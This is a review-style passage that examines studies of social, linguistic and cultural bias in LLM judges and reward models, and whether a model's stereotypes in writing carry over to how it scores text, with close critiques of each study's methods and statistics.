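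Some of the data fit this explanation. Reward scores varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. Accuracy was also less stable than the paper suggests, with one reward model ranking 97% of chat pairs correctly in English and 56% in Hebrew. In *M-RewardBench*, the source of the translated test set, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy outside English was about 3% lower for judges and over 8% lower for the other reward models.

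In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five judges assess answers that were all correct, across five tasks and 25 languages. Judges often gave different verdicts on the same answer in different languages, and agreement was worst in low-resource languages. Average agreement was about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all verdicts are the same. For example, Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, accepted 93% of the correct translations, but its kappa on them was only 0.13.

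*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites Fu and Liu among several studies in which judges gave lower scores to low-resource languages. If evaluators are less discerning in those languages, we would expect them to give lower scores to correct answers and higher scores to bad ones. This explanation remains a guess because the studies used different tasks and languages. Scoring both the better and the worse answers in all 23 languages would test it directly.

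### Choosing between languages

Judges can also favour English when comparing answers in two languages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues gave seven judges questions that each had a correct and an incorrect answer. One answer was in English and the other was in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, judges were usually more accurate if the correct answer was also in English. They therefore tended to choose the English answer whether or not it was right. When the question was in the other language, some judges still favoured English and others favoured the language of the question.

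The preference for English answers to English questions may be reasonable, because someone who asks in English usually wants an answer in English. That reason does not justify preferring an English answer when the question is in Swahili. Both results are consistent with the higher scores for Hindi, because in that test the prompt and answer were in the same language and the evaluator never saw the English version.

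### Does the conversion change the quality?

The main objection to all these tests is that the converted text may be worse or less natural than the original. This objection is strongest for the rule-converted dialect, because conversion errors would also lower the scores that reward models give it, and this could be mistaken for bias against the dialect. In one converted answer, "lift each other up" became the unnatural "lift eat otha up", and a refusal of "that request" became a refusal of "no request", which changes the meaning.

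Mire and colleagues rely on earlier checks of the conversion rules. Three speakers of the dialect judged the results of each grammar rule acceptable in at least 91% of cases. To check the spelling rules, linguistics students who speak the dialect rated converted social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The dialect classifier gave the converted answers a score of only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for human-written dialect. Part of that difference may arise because the classifier's training texts and most of the human-written texts are tweets.

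The uniform preference for standard English disappeared on the human-written texts, as we would expect if reward models were partly penalising conversion errors. The missing prompts could also explain the change, so the comparison is inconclusive. Conversion errors could also have caused the loss of accuracy, since errors in both answers could make it harder to tell which is better.

Yang addressed two parts of the objection. Standard sentences and their rule-converted dialect versions had similarities above 0.98 according to an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that reflect their meaning. This is little evidence that the dialect versions sound natural. Yang also compared dialect with random typing errors and with translation. Dialect lowered language models' accuracy on the reasoning problems by 3.1 percentage points, while typing errors and translation lowered it by at most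 1.2. It is unclear whether dialect also affects reward scores more than typing errors do, because Yang did not test reward scores with typing errors.

The objection is weaker for the 23 languages, because clumsy translation should normally lower a score and so would tend to hide the evaluators' leniency. Zhou, Resck and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues report using Google Translate and then having people check and filter the results. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish then agreed with the original choice of the better answer in 94% to 98% of the items they checked.

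Translation could still have raised some scores, because the scored answers were the worse ones and a translation might soften an insult or blur a mistake. Only the English text was original. But translation cannot explain the whole pattern, because Hindi scored well above Italian and both were translations. The judges' instructions were also in the language being tested, so the wording of the scale might have affected their scores. However, the reward models received no instructions, and they also tended to score lower-resource languages higher.

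### Weaker writing and higher scores

Language models generally perform worse in languages with less training data. Zhou, Resck and colleagues cite benchmarks that show this, but they did not have their evaluators write in the 23 languages. The evaluators give a bad Hindi answer a higher score than its English original, even though they may write worse answers in Hindi than in English themselves.

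The errors may still share a cause. A model with little training data in a language could write worse in it and also miss mistakes when scoring it, which would make its scores more lenient. If the shared cause is a stereotype, writing and scoring should favour the same groups, but they need not if the cause is a lack of competence.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues found some support for a link between reward and unfamiliarity. They measured how improbable an answer was under each reward model's base model by summing the negative log-probabilities of its tokens. In all four reward models, languages with less probable text tended to receive higher rewards, with rank correlations from 0.35 to 0.67, though the lowest was not statistically significant. A metric that used the total log-probability as its score would instead favor languages with more probable text. The pattern depends on using the total,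 because the average per token hardly differed between languages. Within a single language, less probable answers received higher scores in some tasks and lower scores in others.

Unfamiliarity also does not predict whether evaluators will score dialect higher or lower. In Yang's tests, base models assigned lower probability to African-American English than to standard English, and all eight chat models answered fewer questions correctly when the questions were in dialect. Yet the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested gave lower scores to answers that had been converted to dialect. One possible reason is that evaluators treat dialect as standard English with mistakes, but have no such standard version to compare a Hindi text with.

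## Comparisons with human raters from different groups

Researchers can also compare an evaluator's ratings with those of people whose gender, race or education they know. The people and the model rate the same unaltered texts, and the researchers check which group's ratings the model matches best. This design suits questions on which people disagree, such as how offensive a comment is.

### Averages can hide disagreement

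In an example from *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies. On a scale from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), the men gave 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. A judge that puts half of its probability on 2 and half on 3 also averages 2.5, so it appears to agree equally well with men and women when only averages are compared. But its probabilities match the men's ratings exactly, and it gives no probability to the ratings of 1 and 5 that three of the women chose. Comparing majority labels would not reveal this difference, since neither group has a majority.

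The study therefore compares whole distributions. Let P_k be the probability the judge gives to ratings up to k, and Q_k the share of the group's ratings up to k. The similarity is

s = 1 − (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|) / 4

The sum in brackets measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The judge in the example has a similarity of 1 with the men. With the women, the four differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so the similarity is 0.75.

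### The raters that models match by default

The full study used 43,402 ratings from 971 people, covering the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails. The researchers ran 23 open models, 11 base and 12 instruction-tuned, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each text, they read the probabilities that each model gave to the five possible ratings.

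When the prompt did not describe a rater, nearly all the models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The average gap in similarity between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The gap between men and women was less than 0.01. Across the three tasks together, every model was closest to raters with a college degree. On offensiveness, however, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to raters with a high-school education or less.

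Part of the racial gap arises because many texts had only one Black or Asian rater. If a judge splits its probability evenly between 2 and 3, its similarity is 1 with a pair of raters who answered 2 and 3, but only 0.875 with a single rater who answered 2. The group with more raters gets the better match even if both groups hold the same range of views. When the researchers kept one random rating per group for each text, the base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed. The racial gaps also shrank in the instruction-tuned models but kept their direction in all 12, so the order of the groups is better established than the size of the gaps.

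In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared single ratings from nine models, including GPT-4, with the average rating from each group of human raters. The models were closer to White raters on both politeness and offensiveness. Most were also slightly closer to women on politeness, but only one showed a gender difference on offensiveness.

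Both studies took their politeness and offensiveness ratings from the same collection, POPQUORN, so this is not independent confirmation. The number of raters also affects how large a model's error appears. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a model that predicts a group's true average perfectly will still differ from a single rater's score by about 0.8 points, but from the mean of four raters by only about 0.4.

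It is also debatable whether the default is a bias. White raters are the largest group in the data, so the overall average rating is closer to theirs than to Black raters', and a judge that reproduced it perfectly would show the same default. That judge would be acceptable to someone who thinks the average person should set the standard for offensiveness, but it would work poorly for a platform that wants to know what offends Black users.

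In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also found that models match some groups of human raters better than others, but on one dataset different models resembled different groups.

### Telling the model who the rater is

Developers could try to correct the default by describing the rater in the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested whether a model's ratings moved closer to those of a demographic group when the prompt told the model it belonged to that group, for example that it was White and 35 to 39 years old.

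In the instruction-tuned models, profiles had almost no effect on average, but similarity rose slightly for White raters and men, and fell for women, Asian raters and especially Black raters (by 0.033). A model asked to answer as a Black person therefore matched Black raters' judgments less well than a model given no profile. Profiles did the most harm on offensiveness, where the profile of a Black woman lowered similarity by 0.087. No minority profile lowered similarity on politeness. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles.

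The table shows how the profiles changed the average offensiveness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. An accurate profile would move the ratings by about as much as the group's ratings differ from the average of all raters.

| Group | Raters' difference from the overall average | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
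| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | 0.010 |
| Women | 0.003 | −0.026 | 0.039 |
| Men | 0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |

The researchers conclude that profiles evoke a stereotype of the group. The differences between groups support this, because a change that affects all profiles equally cancels out. Black raters scored the comments 0.070 higher than White raters did. In instruction-tuned models, the gap between the Black and White profiles was 0.106, about 50% larger. Women and men gave nearly the same ratings, but the instruction-tuned models rated comments 0.043 higher with a woman's profile than with a man's.

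The base models' ratings differed by 0.075 between the Black and White profiles, close to the real difference, and by 0.018 between the profiles of women and men. The models therefore already gave higher offensiveness ratings for women's profiles before instruction tuning, and this gap more than doubled after it. This is consistent with the tuned models inheriting part of the bias from the base models. However, the base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five ratings and received prompts in plain text instead of a chat format, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

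Profiles also changed the match for reasons other than stereotypes. On offensiveness, the profiles that raised a judge's ratings most also reduced the match most (correlation −0.93). On politeness, the judges' ratings started far too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people, so almost any increase improved the match. Only five of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed. A profile can therefore improve the match by correcting a general error, without giving the model any accurate information about the group.

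The harm was also more consistent than the benefit across prompt wordings. A second version of the prompt presented an interview in which the model had already described itself as, for instance, White. With this version, profiles made the instruction-tuned models less similar to all 16 groups, including White raters and men.

Sun and colleagues also got mixed results when they asked models how offensive or polite a person from a given group would find a text. Naming the group improved GPT-3.5's predictions of Black raters' offensiveness ratings but not GPT-4's, and it worsened both models' predictions of Black raters' politeness ratings. Some models also refused to answer more often when the prompt named a group, which makes the comparison between prompts with and without a group less reliable.

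### Whose opinions reward models reward

*Reward Model Perspectives* applied the same idea to seven open reward models, mostly in 2024. It mainly used OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from US opinion surveys with answers from 60 demographic groups. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question. The study converted the scores into shares with the exponential formula used in the Bradley–Terry model, then compared these shares with each group's answers.

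Overall similarity to human respondents depended mainly on the reward model, and ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a second dataset, PRISM. But the ranking of groups by similarity was largely consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from people with more extreme political views. Rankings of income groups were very similar across models (0.91), but rankings by US citizenship were almost unrelated (0.05).

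The good match with less educated people seems to conflict with the default towards college graduates in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, but agreeing with a political opinion is a different task from rating a comment. The scale of the rewards may also have affected the ranking. Rewards 0.1 apart become shares of about 52% and 48%, while rewards 3 apart become 95% and 5%. A reward model whose scores differ little therefore produces nearly even shares, and will tend to match groups whose members are divided. The study does not separate this effect from a real similarity of opinion.

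In the paper's stereotype tests, the reward model UltraRM was among the most accurate on BBQ, but on StereoSet it preferred the stereotype for every demographic group. Three other models chose stereotypes, anti-stereotypes and unrelated sentences about equally often. They would look neutral if a tester compared only stereotypes with anti-stereotypes, but they did not reliably reject unrelated sentences, such as one about a dog paired with a description of an Arab man. All seven models did worse on BBQ questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

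The study also tried to steer the reward models by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey question with the group member's answer. All three only slightly changed how well the models matched people's opinions, and most models matched the target group better without them. On StereoSet, the added descriptions made two of the five models tested more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely.

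### Cultural errors that local readers notice

People who live in a culture are the natural raters of text about it. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether model judges notice the mistakes that such people notice. It contains 1,050 long answers by language models, including stories and advice, about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two model judges marked errors in each answer. The final set contains the 7,470 errors that were confirmed by every person who checked them.

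Some of the errors are wrong facts or faulty language. Others involve what *JuICE* calls "thick" cultural meaning, where nothing is strictly false but a local reader would find the text odd. For example, a story set in Bangladesh takes place in a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. A story set in Indonesia presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but people there associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

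The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked were real errors. These figures may overstate its performance, because an earlier Gemini model had helped to find the errors. No judge detected more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The six best judges detected 38% to 69% of factual mistakes about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of cases where cultural context was missing. Giving an open model definitions and examples of each type of error raised its detection rate for thick errors by 6.8 percentage points, but the model also marked more passages that were not errors.

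These results show that judges do one kind of evaluation poorly, but not that they favour a culture. The judges also missed errors in answers about the United States, and *JuICE* warns against comparing countries by score because the types of error differ from country to country. The native speakers came mostly from universities, so older or less educated readers might object to different things.

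#### Agreement by community

Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, compared judges across five African communities: Hausa in Nigeria, Luo and Kikuyu in Kenya, AmaXhosa in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique. Nineteen members of these communities rated how well 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes fitted their culture, on a scale from 0 to 100. Five judges scored the stories with the same instructions. The table gives the range of correlations across the judges. The last column is the intraclass correlation between the human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement.

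| Community | Correlation between judges and local raters | Agreement among local raters |
|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Hausa | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kikuyu | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Xichangana | 0.39 to 0.51 | 0.33 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.63 |

Disagreement among the raters cannot explain the low correlations for AmaXhosa stories, because Luo raters agreed with each other about as well as AmaXhosa raters did. None of the AmaXhosa correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But with about 40 stories, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.10 to 0.63, so the judges' scores may still agree somewhat with the raters' scores.

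Noise in the human ratings matters more for Xichangana. If four people rated each story, an agreement of 0.33 would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.8. Nearly all the human scores were also low, which left little variation to predict. But noise does not explain why the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points too high on average. The local raters gave these stories an average of 24.5 and complained, for instance, about Brazilian-sounding grammar in the Portuguese text. For Kikuyu stories, two judges gave scores that were 14 to 16 points too low.

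A developer who used one pass mark for all five communities would therefore accept Xichangana stories that local readers reject, and might reject Kikuyu stories that they like. This difference may be due to language rather than community, because only the Xichangana stories were in Portuguese. Ochieng and colleagues recommend checking both a judge's correlation and its average error in each community before relying on it.

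### Human ratings are not a neutral standard

All these comparisons use some group's ratings as the target, and the choice of group can change the result. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, had five American and five Chinese raters evaluate 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings. They were looking for differences such as how people see convenience-store food, which many Americans associate with low quality but many people in China associate with fresh, reliable meals. The raters agreed well within each group, but the correlation between the groups' ratings was −0.12.

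Six judges, three from American and three from Chinese developers, were closer to the Chinese raters overall. Their average error on the five-point scale was 1.03 points against the Chinese ratings and 1.37 against the American ones. Lee and colleagues attribute much of this to how rarely the judges gave low scores, with ratings of 1 or 2 making up only 6% to 16% of the total. The Chinese raters gave higher scores on most of the disputed images, so any judge that avoided low scores would be closer to them. Telling the judges to answer as Americans reduced the difference but did not remove it. A judge can therefore match one group closely because of a general scoring habit that has little to do with that group's culture.

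Most checks on judges do not report results for separate groups. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human raters from North America, and acknowledges that the ratings may reflect the raters' own cultural and linguistic perspectives. Human ratings can also contain the stereotypes that a tester wants to find. Agreement with people therefore does not establish that a model is fair, as *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) points out. If most raters think a story about a surgeon is more realistic when the surgeon is a man, a judge that copies them will agree with people but fail the minimal-pair test.

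### Texts that different groups write

Evaluators can also score texts written by members of different groups. These texts are more realistic than rewritten ones, but they differ in topic, length and quality as well as in who wrote them.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, report significant "group unfairness" in all eight reward models they tested. Their groups are academic disciplines, such as physics and economics, which they treat as occupations, so the result is not direct evidence about bias by gender, race or nationality. For each of eight disciplines, they took 2,000 papers, wrote prompts asking for an abstract to fit each title, and had the reward models score the real abstract as the response.

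Even for disciplines, the test cannot establish unfairness. Song and colleagues assume that the abstracts are equally good in every field, without having people rate them. Each abstract also answers a different prompt, so the rewards may not be comparable.

They also report that better reward models are fairer, measuring unfairness as the largest gap in average reward between two disciplines, divided by the overall average reward. Adding a constant to every reward changes this measure without changing any preference. For example, if the two disciplines with the largest gap average 1 and 2 and the overall average is 1.5, the measure is 67%, but adding 10 to every reward lowers it to 9%. Nemotron-4-340B, one of the two models that looked fairest on this measure, had the second-strongest differences between disciplines in a standard statistical test.

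#### First language and gender in essay scoring

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) examined social groups more directly in a study of essay scoring, *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*. They started with over 25,000 essays by American school students, dropped unsuitable topics, set some essays aside as examples and tested GPT-4o on the remaining 5,600 or so. Trained people had graded every essay from 1 to 6. In separate sessions, GPT-4o graded each essay, guessed the writer's gender and guessed whether the writer was a native speaker of English. It could answer "uncertain" when guessing.

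GPT-4o guessed gender for only 4% to 13% of the essays on each topic, and 86% to 96% of those guesses were right. It guessed first language for nearly every essay and was right 75% to 87% of the time. But about 90% of the students were native speakers, and always answering "native" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o on five of the six topics. The exception was distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native speakers and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, which is the best evidence that it can recognise non-native writing.

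Scoring errors differed little by gender. They differed more by first language, but the difference depended on whether GPT-4o had guessed the writer's first language correctly. When it had, its grades missed the human grades by 0.21 points more for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it had not, the error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers. These averages do not show whether the grades were too high or too low.

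The pattern could mean that GPT-4o grades writers differently because it recognises them as non-native, but the way Yang and colleagues divided the essays would produce a similar pattern even if it did not. The essays with correct guesses are non-native writing that looks non-native and native writing that looks native, so the language of the two groups differs as much as possible. Any evaluator that has trouble grading unusual English would show its largest gap on these essays, even if it made no inference about the writer. Topic may add to the gap, because two-thirds of the non-native speakers' essays were about distance learning. Grading each essay twice, once with a note that the writer is a native speaker and once with a note that the writer is not, would show whether the writer's identity affects the grade.

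## Studies of the same model as generator and as evaluator

To test whether bias carries over from writing to scoring, researchers need to measure bias in both tasks in the same models. Only a few studies do this, and they rarely have the models score the quality of a text.

### Stories and harm ratings from the same 23 models

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 models from ten developers write short stories, looked for stereotypes that recur across the stories, and then asked the same models how harmful those stereotypes are.

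Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as being Jewish or working in agriculture, and one situation, such as going to a job interview, but left the rest of the character's background open. Combining 79 facts with 36 situations gave 2,844 prompts, which native speakers translated from English into nine other languages. The models wrote one story per prompt, about 650,000 in total. Three small language models then recorded 19 attributes of each main character, including gender, religion, education and income, and marked an attribute "unknown" if the story gave no clear evidence of it.

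From these profiles, the researchers calculated how much more often one attribute value occurs together with another than it does overall:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

For example, if 10% of all main characters work in finance but 25% of the Jewish ones do, the lift is 2.5. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580 across all models and languages.

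In the last step, 247 people in the UK read statements of these associations, for example that characters with a basic education are more often conservative than others. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each one reinforces a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each association, and all 23 models answered the same question three times. An association counted as harmful if its median human rating was at least 4.

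All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 benign ones. Every model disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts. About a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models.

The models' average harm ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the human averages. The ordinary correlation was 0.64 for the averaged ratings and between 0.46 and 0.59 for individual models. Noise in the human ratings accounts for part of the disagreement, and correcting for it would raise the correlation of 0.64 to roughly 0.8.

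The remaining disagreement depended on the attribute. Models gave lower harm ratings than people did, by 0.13 to 0.31 points, to associations involving age, marital status, political orientation, education, urban or rural residence, employment, income, religion and immigration status. They gave higher harm ratings to associations about gender, by 0.12 points, and about being cisgender or transgender, by 0.15 points.

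Most harmful associations in the stories involved a character's professional field, education, employment or income. Models also underrate harm related to education, employment and income when they judge text, so Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that the blind spots in writing and judging overlap, making self-judgment a fragile safeguard.

### How strong is the overlap?

Three of the four attributes that dominate the harmful associations are among the nine for which models underrate harm. This is weak evidence of a connection, because four attributes drawn at random from the full 19 would include at least three of those nine about a quarter of the time. The attributes are also not independent, because a single association, such as one between low income and basic education, counts towards both of its attributes.

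Both measures also depend on human ratings. Suppose British raters are unusually sensitive to class stereotypes and rate every association about income 0.3 points higher than other people would. More of these associations would then count as harmful, and the models' ratings would be 0.3 points further below the human ones. The models would look worse on income by both measures, even though their text and ratings had not changed.

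Random errors in the human ratings have a similar effect on individual associations, and with only eight raters these errors can be large. On average, the raters considered a link between living in a city and having no children more harmful (4.29) than a link between being Jewish and working in finance (3.86). The researchers could remove the effect of random errors by using half the raters to decide which associations are harmful and the other half to measure the models' underrating. They would need other panels to remove a bias that the whole panel shares. All the raters lived in the UK, and 90% were White.

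The contrast with gender is also partly an artefact. Stories rarely mention whether a character is cisgender or transgender, so the models that read them usually recorded "unknown". Few associations could therefore appear for this attribute, whatever stereotypes the stories contained.

The rating task also differs from ordinary scoring because the models rated a sentence about frequencies and did not see any stories. A single story about a Jewish banker may be unobjectionable, since the stereotype lies in how often such characters appear. A judge that reads one story at a time cannot detect that pattern, even if it would recognise the stereotype in a summary of thousands of stories.

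### Comparing models instead of attributes

The reported overlap is for all 23 models combined. If the two biases share a cause, a model that writes a stereotype more often than other models should also rate it as less harmful than they do.

In a rough comparison of the published figures, developers whose models wrote more harmful associations tended to have models that rated harm more leniently. The models' average harm ratings, calculated from the paper's regression results, range from about 1.9 for Gemma 4 31B to 3.4 for GPT-5 Nano. Google's four models each wrote 35 to 45 harmful associations and gave an average rating of about 2.1. OpenAI's six models each wrote 22 to 33 and gave an average of about 3.0. Across the ten developers, the correlation between leniency and the number of harmful associations is about 0.6, using the midpoint of each developer's range.

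With only ten developers, the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 0.9. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception because it wrote the most harmful associations of Anthropic's three models but gave the harshest ratings. More importantly, a model can be lenient in general without being especially lenient towards the stereotypes it writes. When Le Jeune and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating, most of the differences between developers disappeared.

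The researchers released the stories, the character profiles and every model's ratings, so a better test is possible. For each model and association, one could take the lift in the model's stories and the harm rating it gave, and subtract from each the value predicted by the model's general tendency and the association's average across models. Suppose a model rates an association 2.9, the average across models is 3.5, and this model's ratings are generally 0.4 points below average. Its expected rating is 3.1, so it is 0.2 points more lenient towards this association than expected. If models are unexpectedly lenient towards the stereotypes that are unexpectedly frequent in their own stories, their two biases are connected.

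This calculation leaves out the human ratings, which are the same for every model and so cannot explain differences between models. It would use about 36,000 combinations of model and association, but these are far from independent because many of the models are closely related. It would still cover only ratings of stated associations. To study ordinary scoring, researchers could have each model grade the released stories for quality and check whether stories with stereotyped characters score higher.

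### Stereotypes that models recognise but still write

Models can avoid stereotypes when answering questions and still reproduce them when writing stories. Le Jeune and colleagues cite figures showing that Claude Opus answers 99.7% of BBQ questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 disproportionately linked Jewish characters to finance in its stories.

Part of the explanation is that BBQ allows the answer "unknown", whereas a model writing text has to invent the missing details, and the prompts in this experiment required many of them. The models produced fewer harmful associations when instructed not to rely on stereotypes, but a request for "fairness and objectivity" made almost no difference. The models could therefore avoid some of the stereotypes, but did not do so by default.

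*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two tasks using the same BBQ items, edited to hide who did what. In one item, a man and a woman have both left graduate school. "One" plans to marry and adopt children, while "the other" has a job offer from an uncle. A model continues the story, and GPT-4 then reads the whole text and answers the original BBQ question about who chose a different career. The model also writes a second story that introduces the man and the woman in the opposite order. A model that always treats "one" as the first person mentioned is neutral, because it assigns the marriage plans once to the man and once to the woman.

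The bias score is the share of story pairs that follow the stereotype minus the share that reverse it. For example, if 28 of 100 pairs follow the stereotype, 12 reverse it and 60 are neutral, the score is 0.16. Ten models scored between 0.10 and 0.18 in English and between 0.13 and 0.25 in Korean. In English, models' bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions had no relation to the bias in their stories, and in Korean the relation was weak and negative (p = 0.048).

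This is evidence against using BBQ to predict bias in stories, but a real relation would have been hard to detect with ten models whose English story scores differed by at most 0.08. The standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the lowest bias in English and the second-highest in Korean.

*FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) included a task closer to evaluation. It tested 14 models on stereotypes about 85 Indian castes, religions, regions and tribes. In the plausibility task, a model chose the more plausible of two descriptions that differed only in the group named (a minimal pair). In the judgment task, it decided who was probably responsible for an ambiguous event. In the generation task, it wrote a longer text about two groups and two stereotypes without being told which stereotype was associated with which group. For one prompt, the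 model had to write a report on an argument between people from the North East and people from Jharkhand, in which one side mocked the other's attachment to their villages.

Across all tasks, the models matched groups to their stereotypes in over half of cases on average, and most often in generation. Nawale and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 33%, treating refusal as one of three possible responses. That rate suits the two tasks that involve choosing an answer better than it suits writing. A model that writes about two groups and specifies which one is attached to its villages would match the stereotype half of the time by chance. Some models, including GPT-4o, also often declined to choose in the plausibility task, which kept their stereotype rates low. The higher rate in writing may therefore be partly due to the task format. Checking whether models with higher rates in one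 task also have higher rates in the others would test carry-over more directly than comparing task averages.

### Explicit and implicit bias

Psychologists distinguish *explicit* bias, which people express when asked about a group, from *implicit* bias, which appears in indirect tests of association. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to six chat models.

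In the indirect test, a model filled two blanks in a sentence that linked one blank to a topic such as career and the other to a topic such as family. It chose from ten words, five for each of two groups, such as men's and women's names. The result counted as stereotyped if both choices fitted the stereotype. In the direct test, the same model read a completed stereotypical sentence, such as one linking men to career and women to family, and rated its agreement on a five-point scale, where "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as stereotyped. The table gives the share of stereotyped results, averaged over the six models.

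| Stereotype | Indirect test | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Gender and career or family | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Disability | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Gender and science | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Race | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The size of the gap between the columns, which Zhao and colleagues emphasise, is hard to interpret. A model that chose two of the ten words at random would get a stereotyped result 28% of the time, and one that always chose one word from each group would get one 50% of the time. The score of 0.36 for race may therefore not indicate a stereotype.

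The order of the stereotypes is more informative, because it is almost the same in both columns. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 Turbo had the two lowest average scores on both the indirect and the direct test. Partial inheritance predicts a similar pattern with a different strength, which Sivakumar and colleagues also found for occupations. With only six stereotypes and six models, though, the similarity could have other explanations. For example, a model may agree that men are associated with male-dominated jobs because this is statistically true.

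A training experiment by Zhao and colleagues provides stronger evidence that the two tests can give different results. They trained two small Llama 3.2 models on preference data that favour harmless answers, and repeated both tests every 100 steps. Explicit bias, measured by agreement with stereotypes, fell almost to zero in the larger model and also fell in the smaller one. Implicit bias, measured by the choice of words that fit stereotypes, stayed roughly stable in both. Preference training may not always reduce explicit bias. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had an explicit score of only 0.03, while the instruction-tuned version averaged 0.21.

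#### Personas and direct questions

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, found a similar gap in simulated decisions. They had models write personas of a given gender, race or political ideology and then make decisions as each persona, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood. They also asked the models directly which group was most likely to have made a certain decision. GPT-4o showed significant differences between groups in 11 of 12 cases when acting as personas, but in only one when asked directly. The much older GPT-3 showed them in two cases when acting as personas and in all 12 when asked directly.

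These numbers overstate how much implicit bias has grown. GPT-3 mostly gave the same response whatever the persona, so its low score reflects insensitivity to the persona more than fairness. The prompts for writing personas also encouraged stereotypes, since the flood version included a question about how likely the person would be to evacuate. Without that context, GPT-4o's decisions about the flood no longer differed significantly by gender or race. Some differences may also be realistic, since several studies that Li and colleagues cite found that women evacuate more often than men.

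#### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning before answering can also change a model's implicit bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) had models match lists of words to one of two groups, such as career and family words to "Ben" or "Julia". Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match with the stereotype. Across 15 stereotypes, turning on reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default. Reasoning made no significant difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B.

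Reasoning did not weaken every kind of association. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral but tend to appear in negative and positive contexts respectively. Scores on these words did not change significantly in any model. One possible explanation is that reasoning lets a model apply what it learned in training about social bias. The result for Claude is the clearest, because the comparison for OpenAI involves two different models.

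If the effect extends to scoring, a judge that reasons before giving its verdict could be less biased than the same model answering immediately. But its reasoning would have to identify the stereotype while addressing a different question, such as whether a story is well written.

### Recognising a stereotype and scoring quality

Most of the direct tests above ask explicitly about a social group. A typical quality prompt asks whether a story is coherent, engaging or realistic, and does not mention stereotypes. A model that can identify a stereotype may not check for one when it rates a story's quality. It may even give the story a higher score because the stereotype seems realistic.

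Direct ratings of stereotypes are therefore of little use for predicting how a model will score quality. They are more relevant to judges that developers use to detect biased text, since the task is nearly the same. Given the attribute differences in *StereoTales*, a filter with one cut-off for all attributes would let through more stereotypes about income and education than human raters would, and fewer about gender.

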